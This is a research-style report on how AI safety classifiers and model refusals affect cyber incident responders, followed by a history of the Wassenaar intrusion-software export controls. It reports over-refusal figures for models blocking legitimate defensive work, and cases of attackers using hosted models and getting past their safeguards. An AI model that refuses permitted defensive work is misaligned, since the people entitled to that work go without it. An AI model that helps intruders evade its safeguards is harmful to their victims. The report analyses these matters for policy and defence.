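Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had by far the strictest result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports findings from two outside testing companies. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on cybersecurity and biology. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of tasks across its ten tests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, mostly because of science questions.

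Anthropic's own figure was even lower: the switch to Opus occurred in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this counts every switch, including those where the classifier was right, so it is an upper limit on total disruption and not a rate of false blocks. All three results can be true because few sessions concern security, but nearly all of a security team's sessions do, so the 5% figure is of little use to such a team.

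Rob T. Lee, head of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told the security news site CSO that in his first tests, Fable 5 moved his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. He did not say how often this happened. Getting an answer from a weaker model is less serious than getting none, and for a simple log query the difference may hardly matter.

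The strictness had a benefit. According to The Hacker News, an outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests for attack planning, exploit development or evasion, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The student study has no comparable measure of how models respond to harmful requests.

Anthropic has since relaxed the blocks in stages. It allowed all users of the next model, Opus 5, to search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocked the same search in compiled programs. Responders usually receive malware in compiled form, and a classifier could easily confuse working out what the malware does with searching it for vulnerabilities.

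Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more frequent blocks than on Opus 5, though its summary gives no rate. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, gives a better measure. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted from Anthropic's own results that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

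Fable 5.2 followed in November. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If they are, most of the blocks that disappeared must have been false. But the percentage does not show how many false blocks remain, or whether incident responders benefited as much as programmers.

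The models' own refusals have changed independently of the classifiers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's performance under its standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders, on tasks it regards as useful for defence. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw can be attacked) under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, or authorised attacks on one's own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

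The model was the same in both conditions, so lack of skill cannot explain the low scores. OpenAI intends most of these blocks because it does not want unverified users to build exploits. Even when a block is intended, a responder checking whether an exploit works against a patched server is still wrongly blocked.

Under standard safeguards, OpenAI's newer model completes slightly less exploit work than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 5% of the exploit requests and 8% of the red-teaming requests. *The safety penalty*, from Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that providers tighten safeguards as their models become better at hacking. OpenAI's figures and the launch of Fable 5 fit that pattern, but later Fable releases blocked less even as they became more capable.

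None of these tests gives a false-block rate for incident response on a current model. A useful test would use real logs and malware and repeat each request several times. It would also separate the model's refusals from the provider's blocks, as BioSecBench-Refusal does for biology. The result would soon need updating. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test on harmless academic questions, warns that a provider can retune a classifier on its servers without changing the model. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure the refusal rate on their own work, which for now is the only way to get the figure they need.

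## Open-weight models in the hands of attackers and defenders

A refusal hinders defenders more than attackers only if attackers can manage without the refused help. The July breach could not test this part of the asymmetry argument because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, running without customer safeguards. Attacks directed by people in autumn 2026 are a better test, and they suggest that safeguards on hosted models do little against routine hacking, although the strongest hosted models probably still have capabilities that open-weight models lack.

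### What attackers used in autumn 2026

On 24 November, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. They attributed the attackers' new speed and persistence to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An attack framework takes a goal from a person, splits it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses a language model to choose each move. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security tests.

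The officials' mention of open models directly supports the premise. Their mention of resellers, who illegally sell access to hosted models, is more ambiguous. Resale hides the attacker's identity from the provider, but requests still pass through the provider's servers, where classifiers can scan them. Resale also suggests that some attackers prefer hosted models to free ones. It is unclear how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

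Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that dozens of groups increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that many get adequate results from older models with weak safeguards. One group attacked a healthcare organisation in Argentina by giving its agent only vague instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries.

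None of this required rare expertise. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the officials as writing that the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers "no new capability". The NCSC's chief technology officer, Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, similarly described the flaws the agents find as unsophisticated and well understood. A safeguard that withholds expert help from attackers would have made little difference to such attacks, since the attackers gained mainly speed and low cost.

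The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. It described campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reported. Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) collects what other organisations have found:

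- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks, at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. It gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins.
- Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud environments. In several attacks, the group went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours.
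- CrowdStrike linked the same tool to a campaign against more than 200 organisations. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

People still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns documented so far.

ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool that anyone can copy. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October after reports of abuse. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and authorised testers. A developer who released a model's weights would have the same difficulty withdrawing them.

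ARTEX needs a separate language model, which its operator could download, rent or buy from a reseller. The number of ARTEX installations is therefore weak evidence of how many attackers rely on open-weight models. The NCSC's statement is better evidence of this than the FBI's warning.

### Attackers also use hosted models

Many attackers have used hosted models despite the safeguards. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the analysis included only those with enough detail to classify.

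The most common use was preparation. About two thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. This matters for the asymmetry argument because an attacker who is refused help with malware can try another model and start the attack later. A responder needs help after the attack has started and cannot postpone it.

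That difference may be shrinking. In the second half of the period, account holders asked for less help with building tools and more with work inside networks, such as listing accounts and extracting data automatically. Anthropic rated 56% of these account holders as medium risk or higher, up from 33% in the first half, though it says better detection may explain part of the rise. An attacker who relies on a hosted model during a break-in can also lose its help halfway through.

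One of the banned users was a group running an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group used Claude Code to carry out large parts of its attacks without human intervention, and broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. A group that skilled could surely have set up an open-weight model, but it chose Claude, presumably because Claude was better or more convenient. Losing access therefore probably hindered it somewhat.

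Cisco Talos writes that state-sponsored groups banned from hosted models "simply moved their research" to models they run themselves, but it cites no source for this. Even if the claim is correct, a group that has to switch to a weaker model mid-campaign still loses time and perhaps some ability.

Anthropic's data cannot show what share of attackers uses Claude, because the company sees only its own customers and catches only some of those who misuse the model. The bans also don't show that the safeguards worked in time. Anthropic could classify the activity of these 832 accounts because Claude had already taken part in it.

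A case from June 2026 shows how little resistance an attacker could meet. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* cites an OALABS Research report on a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless, and edited his CV on a server he used to launch attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he eventually got what he wanted each time.

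Models refused 12.2% of the legitimate requests made by students in the defence competition. The two figures are not directly comparable because the students used older models and a session can contain many requests. But they show that a safeguard can inconvenience defenders without stopping an attacker, even one who uses no other tool. The hacker's models date from late 2025, before Anthropic introduced the much stricter classifiers on Fable 5, so his experience is a poor guide to what an attacker would face now.

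### What the strongest hosted models add

Uren thinks the same hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a user's own machine. That judgement applies to routine hacking, while hosted models had a clear lead on harder work at the end of 2026.

The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

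The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. The NCSC still called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

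In OpenAI's own test, Astra's standard safeguards stopped nearly all requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit. An attacker who wants help at Astra's level has to get past the safeguards, obtain an approved account or wait for open-weight models to catch up. For the hardest attacks, then, the premise that safeguards do little to slow attackers looks wrong for now.

It is uncertain how long attackers would have to wait. An independent evaluation that Uren cites compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with two hosted models released one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In July, Ng (2026) wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open-weight models had "almost caught up" with the best hosted ones. Ng campaigns for open models, and the statement predates Astra.

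*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports on August 2026 research by XBOW, a company that builds automated hacking tools for security testing. XBOW found that cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, had become good enough to be worth using. Six months earlier, such models lost track during moderately complex tasks. Now a user can run a cheap model many times on the same problem and sometimes get better results than with a stronger model that costs too much to run for as long.

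This helps to explain the autumn attacks, since an attacker scanning hundreds of organisations needs only a few successes. It is weaker evidence that the gap no longer matters. XBOW's group of cheaper models includes both open-weight and hosted ones, so not all its results apply to models that attackers can download. Price may also be less of an obstacle than it was in August. Compromising a network with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, so its safeguards are the main thing keeping it from criminal groups.

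The developer of an open-weight model can still limit misuse, but has to do it before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduced score was still 48 points higher than the 33% its predecessor had scored.

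This approach has a drawback for defenders too. A hosted provider can give a hospital's security team more help than it gives a stranger, but Moonshot's change applies equally to everyone who downloads the model. Nobody appears to have measured whether Kimi K3.1 Pro also became worse at explaining malware.

There is good reason for hosted models to block requests to find a way into a hardened network, because attackers would struggle to get that help from open-weight models. Refusing to decode an intruder's commands withholds very little from attackers, since the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did that work for Hugging Face in July and would do it for an attacker as well. Much of the work that a responder needs during an investigation is closer to decoding commands than to breaking into a network.

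### Four ways to keep a model that will answer

Defenders can download the same models. In August 2026, Cisco Talos described four ways for a security team to avoid depending on a provider's safeguards. Talos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells incident response services to organisations that cannot handle a breach alone.

| Option | How it works | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
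| Private hosting | The team runs a model on its own hardware or a dedicated private cloud | High initial spending and specialist staff | Hardware can take months to obtain |
| Rented capacity | A cloud company runs the model that the team chooses, without adding its own filters | Payment for dedicated machines | Dedicated machines are often scarce, and shared ones may bring the filters back |
| Automatic rerouting | The team uses a hosted model and sends refused requests to a smaller model it controls | Upkeep of two systems | The second model may interpret the same request differently |
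| Shared model | An industry group pays for a model and governs it jointly | Contributions from members and time spent agreeing on rules | Every member may need it at once |

Talos gives no prices. It regards the shared model as the most speculative option. Many members of an industry group could be investigating incidents and need the model on the same day if one group of attackers hits more than 200 organisations, as in the autumn campaigns.

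Rerouting looks like the best compromise because a team keeps the stronger model for most work. Talos says it needs little initial investment, but the team still needs hardware or rented capacity to run the fallback model. Rerouting also offers little confidentiality, because the hosted model receives every request first.

A team that hosts its own model avoids refusals by a provider's classifiers, which are not part of the download, but the model can still refuse requests because of its training, as Llama did in the student competition. Talos's claim that such a team avoids the "safety penalty", its term for the time lost to refusals, is therefore only partly true. The team has to test its fallback model on real incident material, just as it would test a provider-hosted one.

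Some security vendors have begun to do this work for their customers. *AIがサイバー攻撃調査を拒否？* (Irei, 2026) reported in October that vendors were building products that can switch between models, or running open-weight models themselves, so that one provider's refusal does not halt an investigation. Greg Clark, chief executive of the threat-detection company ExtraHop, argued that attackers use whichever model suits them and that defenders need the same freedom. Clark has a commercial interest in this argument, but for a small company, using a supplier with a tested fallback is probably more realistic than buying hardware.

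### Researchers who moved to local models

Some security researchers switched to open-weight models because verified access did not solve their problem. TechCrunch reported their complaints in *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* (23 July 2026). Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) and Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) summarise the TechCrunch article.

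Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even within the verified-access schemes. In Antipov's summary, the same request could produce a detailed answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days. Researchers spent time trying to get the model to answer instead of studying flaws. Thompson said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM.

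Inconsistent refusals can be worse for responders than predictable ones, because a team whose model examined a similar malware sample last week has no reason to prepare an alternative. If the team knew the model would refuse, it could send the malware elsewhere from the start.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said testers need attack code because trying to exploit a suspected flaw is often how they find out whether it needs fixing. The flaw may turn out to be unreachable or harmless in practice.

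Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the vulnerability research company Crowdfense, found the verified schemes patronising, but his team would have kept its most sensitive work away from hosted models anyway. The team used hosted models for reverse engineering, and local models to find flaws and write exploits so that details of an undisclosed flaw would not leak. Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, did not use AI to find flaws at all.

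These people look for ways to break into software, so providers intend to block many of the requests they make as unverified users. Their experience shows that verified access could be unreliable in mid-2026, but not how often it failed incident responders.

Similar complaints have come from outside the security profession. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer did not want to wait several days and hand over an identity document for permission to secure the product. This is one angry blog post, but verified-access schemes can easily miss people like the writer, who handle security as a small part of another job.

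### Cost and confidentiality for a small organisation

Unlike Hugging Face, a small manufacturer or a school district usually has nobody who runs open-weight models. To run one, it would have to choose a model, obtain machines with enough memory, connect the model to its logs and keep the system working between incidents that may be years apart. The largest expense may be the salary of someone who knows how to do this.

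Smaller models run on cheaper hardware. If Uren is right that a model on one person's machine can automate routine break-ins, a similar model could probably explain many of the commands those break-ins leave behind. It might fail on harder material, such as the scrambled traffic Hugging Face had to decode, and a team can find out only by testing it on difficult samples before an incident.

A team that rents capacity avoids buying hardware but gives up some privacy, because it has to trust another company with its data even if that company adds no filters. This would be acceptable for many small organisations, since they already keep their email and files with a cloud provider, but a hospital or defence supplier may have legal or contractual duties that rule it out.

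The speed of an attack also limits what a team can arrange once it starts. The group that Microsoft tracked sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours, while hardware for private hosting can take months to arrive. Renting hardware is faster, but someone still has to open an account, choose a model and get permission to upload the evidence while the team is trying to contain the breach.

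### Objections to Chinese models

GLM and Kimi, the models defenders name most often as substitutes, are both Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December.

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report calling American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

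Their examples were companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which use the models in their businesses. The warning about removal applies much less to a responder who loads a model onto an isolated machine for a week and then deletes it. Isolation also prevents the model from sending stolen passwords anywhere. But the model could still overlook traces of a particular attacker, by mistake or because somebody trained it to, and a responder who trusted it might declare a compromised server clean. A team investigating a group linked to the Chinese state has the most reason to worry about this and should check important findings by other means.

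If Congress adopted the recommended ban without an exception for incident response, the infrastructure operators and federal contractors that most need a fallback could lose access to the strongest open-weight models. CISA's list of recent victims includes infrastructure operators and federal agencies. Their attackers would continue to use the same models. American open models, if they were good enough, would give defenders a fallback that the ban allows, so the chairs' proposal to build them up would help defenders more than the ban would. Until then, responders bound by the ban would need reliable access to American hosted models, and false blocks on those models would do more harm.

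### Where the defenders' disadvantage lies

Defenders do worse than attackers with open-weight models even though both can obtain them. An attacker can download a model, connect it to a framework and start when ready. A defender may need approval from a legal department, a budget for a tool that might never be used and a trained person on duty when the breach happens. Company rules may also forbid using the model or uploading incident data to a rented server. If a provider stopped refusing responders' requests, defenders would have one fewer obstacle but would still face these.

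Officials who have studied the attacks describe the problem similarly. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November statement, had warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He thinks autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. Part of the reason is presumably that an attacker's agent can crash a victim's server with little harm to the attacker, while a defender's agent that disconnects the wrong server may shut down the defender's own business.

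Mistakes in analysis are also more harmful to defenders. Running a cheap model repeatedly, as in XBOW's finding, works well for an attacker, who knows at once when an attempt has succeeded. A defender can sometimes check an answer as easily, for example when a decoding method turns scrambled traffic into readable commands. But a defender has no such signal that an intruder has left the network or that a list of stolen passwords is complete, and running a weaker model ten times does not settle those questions. The same open-weight model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than to a responder, so responders have reason to want the best hosted models as well as a fallback.

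The FBI's December advice would make defenders less dependent on language models during an incident. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating machines, and have staff review the actions afterwards. Ordinary security software can disable an account without a language model's explanation of the malware. An organisation that has set this up in advance can limit the damage while its analysts look for a model that will answer their questions.

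## The Wassenaar dispute over intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

Export-control law already contains an exception for incident response, which governments added only after defenders complained. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to require licences for tools used with spyware. Security companies objected that the wording also covered their work, including the malware and analyses that responders send one another during an attack. The members took four years to add the exception to the international text, and the United States took another four to put its version into force.

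### Why Britain and France wanted controls

When governments fell in the Arab uprisings of 2011, their archives showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. Human rights groups brought complaints in France against Amesys, which had allegedly supplied the Libyan government. Campaigners in Britain wanted limits on sales of software that let repressive states read messages and watch people through their webcams. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), the British and French governments negotiated the new controls in 2013.

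Wassenaar's members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member then writes licensing rules into its own law. Exporters of listed goods need a licence, which officials may grant. Wassenaar itself cannot stop a sale. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that members cannot veto one another's exports, although members of its Cold War predecessor could. Members can also apply the same text more or less strictly, which became important in the American dispute.

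Anderson (2015) made the fullest human-rights case for export licensing in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, a joint submission with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups. They argued that lawsuits against sellers of intrusion software had achieved little, particularly in the United States. A licence requirement would let officials consider the buyer and the likely use before a sale and penalise companies that broke the rules, and it would give the government some view of a secretive industry. During the American comment period, documents leaked from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team listed Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan among its clients.

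According to the submission, repressive governments could still buy from countries outside Wassenaar, but members' products were often more sophisticated. The dispute over AI safeguards similarly depends on how much worse an attacker's alternatives are.

### What the 2013 text controlled

Wassenaar defined intrusion software by its functions. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American proposal to adopt the controls. It covers software "specially designed" or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that confines a program. The software must also do at least one of the following:

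- extract data from a computer or network-capable device, or modify system or user data;
- modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device can run instructions from outside.

Debuggers and reverse-engineering tools do not count. Spyware generally does, and so do many exploits.

The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (roughly, the technical knowledge) needed to develop it. They did not control intrusion software itself, which many people missed.

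If a police force buys spyware from abroad, these entries require a licence for the console officers use to direct it and the system that plants it on a suspect's phone. The program that ends up on the phone is intrusion software and does not need a licence. A manual on writing new spyware would need one as controlled technology. Leaving out the malware itself avoided a practical problem, since anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border would otherwise have exported a controlled item.

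But defenders' tools can have the same functions. Companies use penetration-testing products such as Metasploit to attack their own systems. Some of these products deliver exploits and control the machines they compromise, much as a spyware console does.

### The American proposal of May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, published its proposal on 20 May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country other than Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from exports to or for the US government. BIS wrote that the controls included penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

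Applicants would have had to describe how their product worked and hand over parts of its source code on request. BIS also planned to deny licenses by default for anything with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. Responders often have to study rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, and zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed.

BIS expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licences and favouring American subsidiaries and commercial partners in friendly countries. It admitted that it did not know how much the rule would affect companies, and asked whether the rule would hinder them in protecting their own or their clients' networks.

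Other members had adopted the controls with less trouble. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) argued that Britain's version did not affect vulnerability reporting or control exploits, while the American version, read plainly, seemed to do both. The American proposal also removed an exception for mass-market software that the Wassenaar text allowed. Some of the problem therefore came from the American drafting, although security companies also objected to the international wording.

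### What defenders expected to go wrong

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. According to its eventual rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters mainly objected that the entries covered far more than the members intended, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research.

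Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands of export licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Google's engineers work in many countries and discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and sometimes in person, and any of these exchanges might have counted as an export. BIS had said information about a flaw and its causes would remain uncontrolled, but Google thought the rule might sometimes cover it. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, also found that the official explanations left the rule too broad and ambiguous.

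Several examples concerned incident response directly:

- **An infected device.** Commenters warned that the victim of a rootkit might need a licence before sharing the device with a foreign forensic specialist, according to Learn Export Compliance.
- **National response teams.** The Department of Homeland Security, or DHS, told Congress that the government's emergency response team, US-CERT, relied on foreign counterparts every day to identify and respond to threats.
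- **A botnet takedown.** Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American negotiators, described defenders in different countries sharing command-and-control software while shutting down a network of compromised machines. Her article, The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, says the 2013 text would have required licences for this.
- **WannaCry.** Moussouris also argued that licensing could have delayed the response to the WannaCry ransomware worm by days, if not weeks.

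These were mostly predictions. The United States never put its 2015 proposed rule into force, so the rule did not delay the response to WannaCry. Moussouris wrote that every other member had adopted the 2013 controls by then, but she did not name a response that their licensing rules had delayed. She did report that uncertainty about the rules had caused researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States.

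Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware testified that more than half of the flaws outsiders reported to the company in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, according to HSToday. He said most of those reports would have required a licence. Yet VMware did receive them, which suggests that the rules in those countries were narrower than he feared or that people ignored them. His evidence is indirect because it shows how much security work crosses borders without measuring how much of it licensing would have stopped.

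### The failed talks of 2016 and the changes of 2017

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, a speech to the House on 29 February 2016, Langevin (2016) welcomed the Obama administration's decision to renegotiate the international text instead. The Commerce Secretary said in March that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed altogether.

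Wassenaar's members change its lists by consensus, and in December 2016 the American delegation failed to persuade the other 40 to accept narrower wording. The software industry group BSA (2017) called for another attempt. Its statement quoted the lawyer Alan Cohn, who said that requiring a licence before "even basic remediation efforts" was a "recipe for disaster".

The members agreed to three main changes in December 2017. They replaced the broad terms "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which made the entries less likely to cover software that merely exchanges data with malware. They excluded products limited to basic software updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises. They also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

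Vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" the people or organisations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation. The purpose must be to resolve the vulnerability.

The members defined cyber incident response as "the process of exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people or organisations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation.

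Both definitions depend on what the parties are doing and on the recipient's role in the repair. Neither requires the sender to hold a qualification or obtain approval. Both are narrower than everyday usage, though. A team that studies malware on its own is doing incident response in the ordinary sense, but the definition of incident response covers only exchanges of information. It also excludes sharing information with a researcher who wants it out of general interest.

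In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris said that specialists call this approach "end-use decontrol". Arms-control officials dislike it because they think a dishonest exporter can too easily evade it by claiming an innocent purpose. The American team persuaded them with detailed technical examples of how much ordinary defensive work the old wording covered. In her view, attacks like WannaCry happened often enough to overwhelm any licensing system that tried to approve each exchange.

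The exclusion covered technology but not software, which left a gap. A written account of how an attacker's control program worked could qualify, but the program itself might not, even though Moussouris's botnet example involved sharing such software. The result could vary by country because, according to Moussouris, some members count source code or compiled code as technology and others do not. Symantec, a security company, welcomed the changes but still considered the underlying definition of intrusion software far too broad.

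### The American rule and License Exception ACE

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 and put it into effect on 7 March 2022, after one postponement. The rule adopts the 2017 exclusions and adds License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. ACE partly fills the gap for software by letting exporters send controlled cybersecurity tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. It depends on the country and the recipient:

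| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country (groups E:1 and E:2) | No |
| A government body in a group D country | No, even for incident response, with narrow exceptions |
| A private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only for incident response, vulnerability disclosure or a favoured end user |
| Most other recipients | Yes |

The United States restricts exports to Group D countries for reasons such as national security, weapons proliferation and arms embargoes. The favoured end users are subsidiaries of American companies, financial firms, insurers and civil medical institutions. Stricter rules apply to some items for analysing traffic across whole national networks.

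The exceptions for governments apply to countries in both group D and group A:6, which in 2021 were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. National response teams there may receive controlled tools to deal with an incident. If the incident affected a favoured end user, police and courts may receive "digital artifacts", meaning software or information found on a system that shows how someone used or compromised it.

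ACE never covers an export if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, at the time of export that someone will use the item against a system without authorisation from its owner or administrator. Misuse that nobody could have foreseen does not by itself break the rule.

BIS made its last changes to ACE on 26 May 2022, after receiving 12 comments on the interim rule. The final rule (Federal Register, 2022) clarified which recipients count as government, including utilities and airports in which a foreign government controls at least 25% of the voting shares. A responder may therefore need a licence to send attack software to a partly state-owned power company in a group D country, even while the company is under attack.

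BIS refused to widen the two definitions to cover routine sharing that was not about a specific flaw or incident. It argued that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' techniques, did not need a licence. It also rejected a request to drop the restriction on people acting for group D governments. A commenter had warned that companies would have to check whether outside researchers had government ties before talking to them, and BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary.

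The online edition of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, showed no further amendment to the exception as of 6 August 2026. A responder also has to check the country groups and the list of controlled items, which are in other parts of the regulations.

BIS estimated that its rule would lead to only 170 more licence applications a year across all exporters, far fewer than Google alone had expected under the 2015 proposal. It put the annual paperwork cost at $2,520, which covers about half an hour of form-filling per application. That figure excludes the cost of working out whether an export needs a licence, which may be the harder task for a small company. One commenter called the estimate far too low but supplied no alternative.

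### Two files and three recipients

Suppose an American responder investigating an attack writes an analysis of the intruders' exploit and recovers the software they used to control compromised machines. The same intruders have attacked a French company, as well as a private bank and a government agency in the same D:1 country. All three victims are trying to remove the intruders, and the responder wants to send each of them both the analysis and the software.

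| Recipient | Written analysis | Command-and-control software |
|---|---|---|
| French company | No licence | No licence |
| Private bank in the D:1 country | No licence | No licence |
| Government agency in the D:1 country | No licence | Licence required |

The analysis may fall outside the controls. According to the *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the controls do not cover descriptions of attackers' techniques, warnings that a system may have been compromised, or exploit code. The analysis becomes controlled technology only if it would help someone develop intrusion software. Even then, the 2017 exclusion applies because each recipient is responsible for repairing its own systems. BIS stated that this exclusion is available for any type of recipient, so it includes the government agency.

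An intelligence service in the same country would not qualify if it only wanted to study the exploit. The responder would need a licence to send the service any analysis that contained controlled technology.

The software needs ACE because the exclusion covers only technology. The French company qualifies as a private recipient outside the restricted groups. The bank qualifies because it is a favoured end user, and also because the transfer is for incident response. The government agency does not qualify for ACE, so the responder must apply for a licence even though the agency faces the same intruders as the bank.

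This answer assumes that the software falls under the cybersecurity entry. Software with working encryption that US rules control, which penetration-testing tools often include, usually falls under separate encryption rules with their own exception. In 2022 BIS added a similar ban on known unauthorised use to that exception, so that exporters could not avoid the ban by adding encryption to a tool. These regulations do not cover software that is already public.

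Whether a license is needed also depends on the type of malware. If a program is itself intrusion software but also directs other malware, BIS treats it as intrusion software and does not control it under these entries. A responder who finds only the program installed on a victim's machine may therefore not need a license, but one who recovers the attacker's separate control program may. Telling the two apart could be difficult during a breach. Sanctions on a particular recipient could also change any of these answers.

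### What the exclusion offers as a precedent

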